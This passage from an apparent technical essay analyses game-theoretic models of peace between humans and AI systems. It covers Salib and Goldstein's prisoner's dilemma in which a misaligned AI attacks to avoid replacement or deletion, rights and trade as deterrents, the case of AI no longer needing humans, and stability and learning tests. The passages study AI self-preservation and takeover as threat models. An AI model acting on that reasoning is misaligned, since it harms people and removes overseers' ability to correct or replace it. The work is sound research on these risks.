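This is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is each side's best response whatever the other does, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein use current law to justify the order of the payoffs. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner gains by replacing a partly misaligned system with a better one, with the backing of the police and courts. The AI therefore expects to lose everything if it does nothing, so threatening it with further punishment doesn't deter it. They also assume that striking first gives an advantage and that mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

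Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. That is true of this table, but not of every change they make to it. They first consider giving AIs a basic right against deletion, which would make obeying humans less bad for the AIs. Suppose this right moves 1,500 from humans to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so exploitation and obedience become the equilibrium. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can produce that equilibrium. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999 from exploiting it, so they would rather leave it alone. If they do, the AI attacks. Salib and Goldstein use this example to argue that basic rights are too fragile.

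They prefer contract rights, which would let AIs and humans trade and sue each other for breach. In their small trading game, an exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, while breaking a contract gives a payoff of 2 because a court awards damages. Trade can continue indefinitely, but an attack ends it. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. AIs would also need property rights, to keep what they earn, and the right to sue anyone who harms them.

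Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Contract rights turn the dilemma into a *stag hunt*, or assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to attack if the other will. (Mossakowski and Grass report that the computer scientist Stuart Russell also proposes an assurance game for humans and AI.) The more trade is worth, the less confident each side must be that the other will cooperate. If trade is worth T in total and the other side attacks with probability q, the expected value of trading is T(1 − q) and that of attacking is 5,000 − 4,000q. With T at 5,001, trading is better only if the chance of attack is below about 0.1 per cent. The limit rises to 50 per cent with T at 6,000 and 83 per cent with T at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect T to be enormous, and they suggest granting rights early, while this still requires a sacrifice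 from humans, as a sign that humans mean to cooperate.

T is enormous only because they leave out discounting. They say that including it would only require more exchanges. But with a discount factor of δ, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. This condition may be easy to meet. If exchanges happen daily, it allows discounting the future by up to about 20 per cent a year, and billions of contracts might be possible. But if the relevant exchanges happen once a year, a 0.1 per cent annual chance that the arrangement collapses is enough to make attack the better option.

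The result depends more on a less visible assumption, that an attacker's *total* payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks. An attack therefore erases whatever the attacker has already earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the model with three rounds in which trade pays 4 per round and an unopposed attack pays 10. Trading throughout gives 12, which beats 10. But if an AI could trade twice, keep its 8 and then attack, it would finish with 18. The prize also stays at 5,000 however rich the other side becomes, although a richer target is usually more tempting. If attackers keep their earnings, trade can still be an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end and the players are patient enough, but not in the three-round game.

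There is evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this result might not apply to an AI, because people on both sides of that conflict will keep needing things from others and an AI may not.

### What humans would have to offer

Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they neither need nor fear humans. They argue that such AIs may be far off, because humans could keep a *comparative advantage*. Even if AIs did every task better, they might gain more by concentrating on their most valuable work and leaving the rest to people.

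*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as that need declines. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce alone. Let x be the share humans must receive to keep their labour and institutions working and to be at least as well off as before AI. If the AI cares nothing for humans, a division can leave both sides better off together than apart only if θ < 1 − x.

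Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that a fifth of them would restore the old standard of living, and human institutions need no more than that. If the AI could produce only 70 per cent as much without humans, it gains by giving them a fifth of the output and keeping 80 per cent. If it could produce 90 per cent as much without them, it would do better to give them nothing. Once it doesn't need humans at all, they can secure their fifth only if they can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Salib and Goldstein suggest something of this kind, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. But the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output.

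Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares it with the world before AI. A peaceful agreement can still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result about trade. In its model, two agents divide their spending between each other and their own production, and money circulates between them. If agent A buys everything from B while B buys everything from A, each ends up holding half of the money. If A spends only on itself, it eventually holds all of it. A will therefore buy from B only if each dollar gets it at least twice as much as it would get by spending on itself. The same applies to B, so for a superintelligence to trade with humans,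 a dollar spent on human work would have to get it at least twice as much as a dollar spent on its own. It is always an equilibrium for neither agent to buy from the other.

The doubling rule depends on a dollar always buying the same amount of benefit and on neither side changing its spending pattern over time. In an ordinary market, the price of human work could fall until somebody wanted it, and the case for comparative advantage relies on that adjustment. So the disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is largely about prices, and neither equilibrium proof can resolve it.

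### Competition between misaligned systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a result that holds in every Nash equilibrium of their game, which avoids the problem of multiple equilibria. The players are AI providers, each with its own aims. Each provider commits to how its model will converse with a user. The user then consults the models and acts, and each provider's payoff depends on her action.

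The theorem has two conditions. The first, *market alignment*, says that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to the user's. Formally, there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state of the world y,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is provider i's utility, u is the user's and ε is the largest error. The second condition is that if any one provider switched to the policy of a perfectly aligned model, the user would make the same decisions whichever provider it was. This holds if such a model could tell her which action is best. In every equilibrium, the user then gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

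This is because, in equilibrium, no provider gains by switching alone to the perfectly aligned policy. The resulting decisions are the same whichever provider switches, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average is nearly the user's own utility, so she wouldn't gain much from the switch and must already be doing almost as well as she could.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing drugs with help from AIs that drug companies sponsor. Suppose that drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B 0.4. Company A's model rates them 0.9 and 0.1, and company B's model rates them 0.3 and 0.7. Both models are biased, but their average matches the true values, so ε is zero. Now suppose that both companies have a stake in drug B, and both models rate the drugs 0.6 and 0.7. Every weighted average of the two models has the same bias. The best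 choice of c leaves an error of 0.15, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 she would get from the worse drug. Competition cancels biases that point in different directions, but AI systems trained in similar ways might well share a bias.

Collina and colleagues found that weighted combinations of language models' answers to public opinion surveys matched individual people better than the best single model did. This only partly supports the first condition, because they measured average squared error and the theorem limits the largest error. They also acknowledge that it may be computationally unrealistic to expect the providers to find an equilibrium, or the user to draw perfect inferences from the models' responses.

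Each AI in this model keeps its objective, so competition doesn't make any of them benign. The user benefits because those objectives offset one another.

### Small changes in beliefs

So far we have assumed that the players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 how much a game's predicted outcome can depend on the higher levels of this knowledge.

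In Salib and Goldstein's stag hunt with trade worth 6,000, a side attacks if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. The game could also include fanatics, who attack no matter what. A *worried* player, who thinks the other side is 60 per cent likely to be a fanatic, will attack. So will a second player, who is certain the other side isn't a fanatic but thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be worried, and a third, who thinks the other side is 60 per cent likely to be of this second kind. The chain can be any length. The hundredth player knows that both sides would prefer peace, knows that the other side knows it, and so on through nearly a hundred levels, yet still attacks. If the chain starts instead with a type that always trades, every player along it trades.

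Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general version. A strategy is *rationalisable* if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who are themselves choosing best responses to some belief, and so on. If every strategy is dominant for some possible type of player, then a small change in beliefs can make any rationalisable strategy the only rationalisable one. So when a game has several rationalisable strategies, a small change in beliefs can rule out whichever one a rule for choosing among equilibria selects.

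The result doesn't apply to the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defection is its only rationalisable strategy. The result also counts a change in beliefs as small even if beliefs differ a great deal at the hundredth level. A strict equilibrium survives if the players are nearly certain of the payoffs, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on at *every* level. That condition is demanding for humans and an AI whose reasoning they can't fully interpret.

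### Players with the wrong model

Players may also be wrong about how the world works, in a way that more experience doesn't correct. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to cover this case. Each player starts with a set of possible models of the world, and the truth may not be among them. In equilibrium, each player believes only the models in their set that best fit the evidence produced by everyone's play, and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. Fit is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If each player's set includes the truth and the evidence is rich enough to identify it, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

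Suppose two strangers play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, then move on to new partners. Every player wrongly believes that partners tend to match the player's move, with some unknown probability m. If everyone cooperates, every partner matches, so the best estimate is m = 1. A player with that estimate expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium of a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual defection isn't a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it would also lead players to estimate that m = 1, and so to cooperate.

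Players can still intend to cooperate after seeing some contrary evidence. If each player defects by accident 10 per cent of the time, partners' moves match in 82 per cent of rounds. Players apply that rate to both moves, so they expect 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 from cooperating and 5 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.72 from defecting, and they still intend to cooperate. A player who looked separately at the rounds in which it defected would discover the mistake, since partners cooperate just as often in those rounds as in the others, and would start defecting.

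A wrong model can also destroy cooperation. In the repeated game, a player facing tit-for-tat may assume that its own moves don't affect how often its partner cooperates. It will defect, see its partner defect in return, and conclude that the partner was never going to cooperate. Better reasoning would help these two players cooperate but would end the cooperation between the strangers, so the effect of greater intelligence depends on which mistake it corrects.

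## Choose a test of stability

Nash's definition covers one player changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It doesn't cover what happens after several players change, so a Nash equilibrium may not survive even a small disturbance.

Suppose that many laboratories, rather than two, choose between the file formats in the earlier example, and that each then works with a random partner. If exactly a third of them use the first format, both formats have an average payoff of 2/3 and no laboratory gains by switching. If a few laboratories switch to the first format by accident and its share rises to 34 per cent, its average payoff becomes 0.68, while that of the second becomes 0.66. More laboratories then switch to the first format, which raises its payoff further. Eventually every laboratory uses the first format, and the population never returns to the equilibrium where it started.

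So "stable" needs a definition of its own, and there are several to choose from.

### Five tests

Most of these tests come from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s. In its standard model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a game in which both sides have the same options. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, either because their users have more offspring or because other players copy them. The model could fit a population of AI systems that developers copy, replace and retrain, but it is a much worse fit for a single AI facing a single government.

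Write u(s, t) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy t, and suppose that everyone in the population plays s.

- *Nash equilibrium.* For every alternative t, u(t, s) ≤ u(s, s).
- *Strict equilibrium.* For every alternative t, u(t, s) < u(s, s).
- *Evolutionarily stable strategy.* First, u(t, s) ≤ u(s, s) for every t, as in a Nash equilibrium. Second, if some other strategy t ties, then s does better against t than t does against itself: u(s, t) > u(t, t). Rare invaders seldom meet one another, so those meetings matter only when the first comparison is a tie.
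- *Asymptotic stability.* After any small enough disturbance, the population stays near its original state and eventually returns to it. This depends on the rule by which the population changes.
- *Stochastic stability.* Mistakes or mutations keep happening, so the population can leave any state. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive fraction of its time there in the long run, however rare the mistakes become.

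The best-known rule of change is the *replicator equation*. If pᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, uᵢ is that strategy's current payoff and ū is the average payoff in the population, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) explains that one equation describes this process both in natural selection and among people who imitate those with higher payoffs. In both cases, a strategy that nobody uses never appears. A population of pure cooperators in the one-round prisoner's dilemma would therefore stay unchanged, even though cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium there. But if a few defectors arrive, they earn about 5 while the cooperators earn about 3, and defection takes over.

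*Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cressman and Apaloo, 2016) sets out how the tests are related. A strict equilibrium is always evolutionarily stable, an evolutionarily stable strategy is always asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, and a state that is stable under that equation is always a Nash equilibrium. Evolutionary stability and asymptotic stability coincide when there are two strategies, but with three or more, a state can be asymptotically stable without being evolutionarily stable.

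These results assume gradual change. Cressman and Apaloo use rock-paper-scissors to show that an evolutionarily stable strategy can be unstable when whole generations replace each other at once. Suppose each player has two offspring, plus one for a win, minus one for a loss and minus 0.1 for a tie. The equal mix of the three strategies is evolutionarily stable, and under the replicator equation a disturbed population spirals back to it. When each generation replaces the last all at once, the population overshoots the equal mix and spirals outwards. With a baseline of ten offspring instead of two, each generation changes the strategies' shares less, and the population spirals back.

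### The stag hunt

The tests disagree about the stag hunt, the kind of game that contract rights would create in Salib and Goldstein's model. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and who are tempted to run after a passing hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave it these payoffs in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), where the numbers are the row player's:

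| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

When everyone hunts stag, switching to hare reduces a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3, and when everyone hunts hare, switching to stag reduces it from 3 to 0. Both states are therefore strict equilibria, which makes them evolutionarily stable and asymptotically stable.

Which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. If a share p hunts stag, stag pays 4p on average and hare pays 3, so the replicator equation becomes

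dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 3).

This is positive only when p is above 3/4. If 80 per cent hunt stag, stag yields 3.2 and spreads to everyone. If 70 per cent do, it yields 2.8 and dies out, even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. There is a third equilibrium at exactly 3/4, but any disturbance moves the population away from it. Hare's basin of attraction is three times as wide as stag's.

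A proof that cooperation is strict or evolutionarily stable would therefore show that an established cooperative population could resist a small group of defectors, but not that a population of defectors would start cooperating. Defectors can't make that change in this hunt, because the replicator equation always leads a population near the all-hare state back to hare.

Mistakes can move the population from one state to the other, but they are much more likely to move it from stag to hare than back. Suppose that seven hunters choose the best response to what the whole group did in the last round, except that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite. If they are all hunting stag, two mistakes in the same round reduce the share of stag hunters to 5/7, which is below 3/4, so the group switches to hare. This happens about once in 500 rounds. To switch back, at least six hunters must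 make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 140 billion rounds.

As mistakes become rarer, the fraction of time spent hunting hare approaches one, so all-hare is the only stochastically stable state. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) proves that in symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, rare mistakes select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. This is the equilibrium whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such an opponent, hare yields an average of 3 and stag yields 2. Stag would have to be worth more than 6 to be risk-dominant. In Salib and Goldstein's game, trade is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000 in total.

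There are three reasons not to take this prediction too literally.

The wait may be extremely long. With 100 hunters instead of seven, 26 must make a mistake at once to end the stag hunt. At one round per second, that would take about 10²¹ years. Sandholm suggests that in large populations with few mistakes, a prediction based on where the population starts is often more useful. The wait can be much shorter if hunters interact only with their neighbours. Skyrms reports a model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which hunters stand in a circle. The population still ends up mostly hunting hare, but gets there much faster.

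The prediction also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that players who earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. In the group of seven, if hunters in the all-hare state still make mistakes 1 per cent of the time but those in the all-stag state do so less than about once in two million rounds, the group spends most of its time hunting stag. That difference in mistake rates is large, but Bergin and Lipman proved that, for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, some choice of small mistake rates makes it the prediction. A claim of stochastic stability therefore depends on a sound account of why mistakes happen.

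Finally, hunters may not meet at random. Skyrms describes a model in which they return more often to partners they did well with. Stag hunters then learn to find each other. If hunters also occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than they change strategies, the whole group gradually switches to hunting stag. If they instead respond to what their last partner did, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never meet each other.

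### What an equilibrium's index can rule out

Each of these results depends on a particular rule of change, and nobody knows what rule future AI systems will follow. Index theory can rule out some equilibria under a whole class of rules.

In a *generic* game, meaning one without special coincidences among its payoffs, every equilibrium has an *index* of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, gives the formula for symmetric two-player games. First add a constant to make every payoff positive. Then take the payoff table for only the k strategies that the equilibrium uses:

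index = (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ × (the sign of the table's determinant).

In Du's example, two players each choose a or b and get 2 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the equilibrium where both play a, the table is the single number 2 and k = 1, so the index is +1. The same is true when both play b. In the third equilibrium, each player picks a or b with equal probability. Its table has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Since k = 2, the sign flips and the index is −1. The three indices add up to +1, as they should.

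Du considers *myopic adjustment*, under which the population never moves in a direction that lowers its payoff against current behaviour, and stays still at a Nash equilibrium. He calls an equilibrium *learnable* if it is asymptotically stable under at least one form of myopic adjustment. A theorem in Demichelis and Ritzberger's *From evolutionary to strategic stability* implies that in a generic two-player game, only equilibria with an index of +1 are learnable. The half-and-half equilibrium does not have an index of +1, so no form of myopic adjustment makes it asymptotically stable. The converse is that every equilibrium with an index of +1 is learnable. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer stated this in 2003 but never published a proof, and Du proved it for generic symmetric two-player games in June 2026.

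Since the indices add up to +1, a game with seven equilibria has four with an index of +1 and three with an index of −1. The test therefore rules out roughly half of the equilibria in a game with many. But *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) notes that every strict equilibrium has an index of +1, so all-stag and all-hare both pass, and the test can't distinguish between them.

Du also gives an example that shows why his theorem needs a generic game. With a third option, c, the payoffs are again 2 for a match and 1 otherwise. If everyone picks each option a third of the time, the determinant is 4 and k = 3, so the index is +1. Yet this equilibrium isn't learnable. In this game, any payoff-improving move raises the population's average payoff, which is lowest at the equal mix (4/3) and reaches 2 when everyone makes the same choice. Once a population has left the equal mix, returning would lower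 the average, so payoff-improving moves can't take it back.

The index misses this because it records only whether the number of independent directions in which payoffs push the population away is odd or even. An index of −1 means the number is odd, so there is at least one such direction, but +1 means only that the number is even, and here it is two. Du's theorem suggests that slightly changing the payoffs would make the equal mix learnable, because some rules could then combine the two outward directions into an inward spiral. But if the change were small enough, the replicator equation would still lead away from the equal mix. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that an index of +1 doesn't guarantee that any particular learning rule leads to the equilibrium. A positive index is therefore weak evidence that an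 equilibrium is stable, while a negative index is good evidence that it isn't.

### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The argument for the golden rule relied on repetition, so the stricter tests need to be applied to the repeated game. With the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the row strategy's totals are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
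|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

If tit-for-tat and permanent defection were the only strategies, cooperation would do very well. Repetition would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Skyrms observes of a similar pair of strategies. Tit-for-tat would spread once its share of the population exceeded 1/17, or about 6 per cent. It would be a strict Nash equilibrium, and both evolutionarily and stochastically stable.

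The third strategy changes this. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate earn 30 against themselves and each other, so the second inequality in the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy fails. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every pure strategy has this problem, including permanent defection. A strategy specifies a response to every possible history, but two players who both use it produce only one history. A mutant that differs only in its response to some other history therefore behaves identically and earns the same.

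A mutant that only ties with the resident strategy can still spread by chance in a finite population, and this can let in a third strategy. Suppose that a fraction c of a tit-for-tat population has drifted to always cooperate. A rare defector earns 14 + 36c on average, which is more than the residents' 30 once c is above 4/9. If always cooperate has replaced tit-for-tat entirely, defection takes over. Defectors couldn't have invaded an all-tit-for-tat population, because they would have earned only 14.

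Defection can collapse in a similar way. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* defects in the first round and then copies the other player, so among defectors it always defects. Once it makes up about 10 per cent of a defecting population, players who cooperate in the first two rounds and then copy the other player can invade. They earn 27 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 8.1 against permanent defectors, while everyone else earns about 10.

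*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that such a path exists out of every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) simulated populations of 512 or 1,024 members, whose strategies were small programs that could grow to any size by mutation. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly.

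This matters for Chaubard's claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would settle on the golden rule. The 2016 theorem doesn't limit how sophisticated the strategies can be, and García and van Veelen conclude that cognition may have little effect on the cycles. They think the way new strategies arise matters more. Developers can copy software exactly, so drift might be much slower among AI systems than among animals. But retraining that gradually removed an unused capacity to retaliate would have the same effect as drift.

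### What can restore stability

Errors break ties between strategies that would otherwise play identically. If players sometimes defect by accident, every history occurs occasionally, so a strategy that responds badly to one of them has a lower expected payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that, with such errors, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history.

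Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this condition. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns exploiting each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player who retaliates first expects a total discounted payoff of about 26.3 from that point on, but would get 30 by forgiving the accident. Tit-for-tat meets the condition if it is modified so that a player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. Permanent defection also meets the condition, so errors can make either cooperation or permanent defection evolutionarily stable.

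Mutation can help in a related way. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that it promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated dilemma. One possible reason is that mutation keeps some defectors in the population. If 2 per cent of players always defect, tit-for-tat earns 9 against each of them and always cooperate earns 0, so tit-for-tat is ahead by 0.18 on average and always cooperate no longer spreads as easily by chance. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that cooperation is generally stable in its model, and that mutations make it more robust against neutral invaders. The mutations in that model favour strategies that respond to some outcomes with certainty rather than at random, so its result doesn't contradict García and van Veelen's result for the full range of strategies.

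If similar players tend to meet each other, defection becomes easier to invade. In a population of permanent defectors, a rare tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector and 30 against another tit-for-tat player. It does better than the defectors, who earn 10, if more than 1 in 21 of its partners play tit-for-tat. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* finds that repetition leads to high levels of cooperation when similar players are even slightly more likely to meet.

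Players can create the sorting themselves by leaving bad partners. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated populations with and without the option to leave. Averaged over a wide range of payoffs and continuation probabilities, cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option, though the exact figure depends on the range they chose. But if everyone cooperated from the first round, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, so in equilibrium new partnerships can't all begin with cooperation. Every equilibrium also remains open to indirect invasion, so partner choice doesn't make cooperation permanent.

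Adding a small payoff penalty for more complicated strategies is realistic and works against cooperation. Permanent defection is about as simple as a strategy can be, so suspicious tit-for-tat no longer ties with it. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) proves that permanent defection then has a *uniform invasion barrier*, which means that no mutant can invade if its share of the population is below a fixed threshold. The more cooperative equilibria can still be invaded indirectly. Always cooperate is also simpler than tit-for-tat, so it would now spread through a tit-for-tat population by selection rather than by luck.

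### Matching the test to the claim

The right test depends on what a writer claims about the objective or behaviour. The last column applies each test to Skyrms's stag hunt.

| Wording of the claim | Test | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would gain by abandoning it alone" | Nash equilibrium | Stag, hare and the 3/4 mix |
| "Anyone who abandons it alone will lose by it" | Strict equilibrium | Stag and hare |
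| "A small group with a different strategy couldn't spread" | Evolutionarily stable strategy | Stag and hare |
| "The population would recover from a small shock" | Asymptotic stability, under a stated rule of change | Stag and hare |
| "Some process of improvement could keep the population there" | Index of +1, in a generic symmetric two-player game | Stag and hare |
| "It will prevail in the long run despite mistakes" | Stochastic stability, with a stated source of mistakes | Hare, if mistakes are equally likely everywhere |
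| "The population will get there from where it is now" | Basin of attraction, under a stated rule of change | Stag if more than 3/4 already hunt it, hare if fewer do |

The "convergent attractor" of *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* belongs in the last row. To support that claim, a writer would have to show that the basin of attraction contains the states in which advanced AI is likely to start. Asymptotic stability guarantees only that the basin contains some small region around the equilibrium. The writer would also have to specify how the systems learn, because *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* notes that in extreme cases a basin can be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another.

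## Check whether reasoning or learning leads to the equilibrium

The argument for the golden rule assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system will find the equilibrium and play it. It might do this by reasoning about the other players before the game starts, or by playing many times and adjusting. Neither method works in every game, and in several of the cases below more intelligence would not help.

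### What reasoning alone establishes

Suppose that the two laboratories choosing a file format are perfectly rational, and that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This *common knowledge of rationality* doesn't guarantee that they choose the same format. Laboratory A may pick the first format because it expects B to, while B picks the second because it expects A to. Each can defend its expectation, because A thinks that B expects A to pick the first format, and B thinks that A expects B to pick the second. Both get nothing, even though neither has reasoned badly.

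In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately showed that common knowledge of rationality restricts players to rationalisable strategies but doesn't narrow their choices further. This restriction leaves each player with one strategy in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out no strategies in the file-format game or matching pennies.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger identified conditions under which players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen. Each player's choice is then a best response to what the others are actually doing.

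When players are unsure of each other's actions, their beliefs about those actions can form an equilibrium. With two players, this happens if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects them to do. Every action Row thinks Column might take must then be a best response to what he expects her to do, and the same holds for Column's beliefs about Row. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also needed to assume that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and that everyone's expectations are common knowledge.

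These conditions require players to know each other's choices or beliefs, which they can't work out just by thinking about the payoffs. Common knowledge of rationality isn't required. A very capable system might learn the other player's choices or beliefs by talking to it, reading its code or dealing with a copy of itself. But then the argument for equilibrium depends on those facts about the situation, and a writer has to establish them.

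### Learning what the other player will do

If players can't deduce each other's strategies, they might learn them, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learning can lead to an equilibrium. In their model, each player starts with probabilities over the strategies the others might be using for the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The main condition is that these beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that no player gives zero probability to anything that can actually happen. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and play comes as close as we like to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

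The players' initial beliefs can decide which equilibrium they reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose each player thinks the other will use permanent retaliation with probability x and always defect with probability 1 − x. Permanent retaliation earns the same as tit-for-tat here, so the earlier threshold applies, and each player expects to earn more by starting with cooperation if x is above 1/17.

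If both players start with x at 0.5, both cooperate, and each correctly concludes that it is facing a retaliator. If both start with x at 0.05, both defect, and each correctly concludes that it is facing a defector. Both pairs reason perfectly, but the first ends up with 3 per round and the second with 1.

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that it tends to conflict with best responding. Suppose Row, in repeated matching pennies, considers every strategy that a program of up to a certain length could carry out. To respond well, she has to predict all those programs, and a strategy that does this is generally too complex to be one of them. If Column considers the same programs and also tries to respond well, each player has ruled out the strategy that the other actually uses. More computing power doesn't solve the problem, because considering more programs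 makes each player's own strategy more complex too.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes a way around this conflict that Thomas Norman found in 2022. Players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play takes, so they can be wrong about what would have happened after other histories. The conflict remains in games where every player loses by being predictable, such as matching pennies.

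Kang builds on Norman's result to argue that language-model agents will approach equilibrium without special training. Language models don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, so Kang makes a weaker assumption: the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, with a probability equal to its current confidence in it, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent's expected payoff is below that of the best action by at most the probability that two such draws would differ. This limit is 0.32 when the agent gives two hypotheses 80 and 20 per cent, and about 0.02 when it gives them 99 and 1 per cent. As evidence accumulates, the loss shrinks to zero, and play comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there.

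This theorem requires the agent to choose from a finite set of candidate strategies for the opponent that includes the real one. Play must eventually reveal the real strategy, or at least narrow the set to strategies that call for the same response. The agent must also carry out the plan it selects, and the game can't be one in which every player loses by being predictable.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games. A *direct* agent picked an action. A *predicting* agent forecast the opponent's next move and responded to it. A *planning* agent picked the opponent's likely strategy from a menu, and simulations of future rounds then determined its best response. After about 190 rounds, all three agents always played actions consistent with some equilibrium in almost every game. The direct agent never did so in a game about selling goods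 of hidden quality. But in the prisoner's dilemma, this measure counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as successes.

In a second experiment, the prompt contained a description of a particular cooperative equilibrium and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. The planning agent followed it at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game, and the other two never did. When the agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the planning agent followed the equilibrium only 73 to 79 per cent of the time, and neither of the others did so more than 15 per cent of the time.

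So a model with the right scaffolding can carry out a cooperative plan once it expects the other side to cooperate. The experiment doesn't show that the model would form this expectation on its own, because the prompt supplied it. Two copies of the same model working from the same menu also meet the grain-of-truth condition much more easily than a human and an AI would.

### Learning that goes round in circles

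Most learning rules are simpler than Bayes' rule. A player just shifts towards whatever is currently paying better. In matching pennies, let p be the probability that Row shows heads and q the probability that Column does. Row gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and Column gets the opposite. If both players follow the replicator equation,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(4p − 2).

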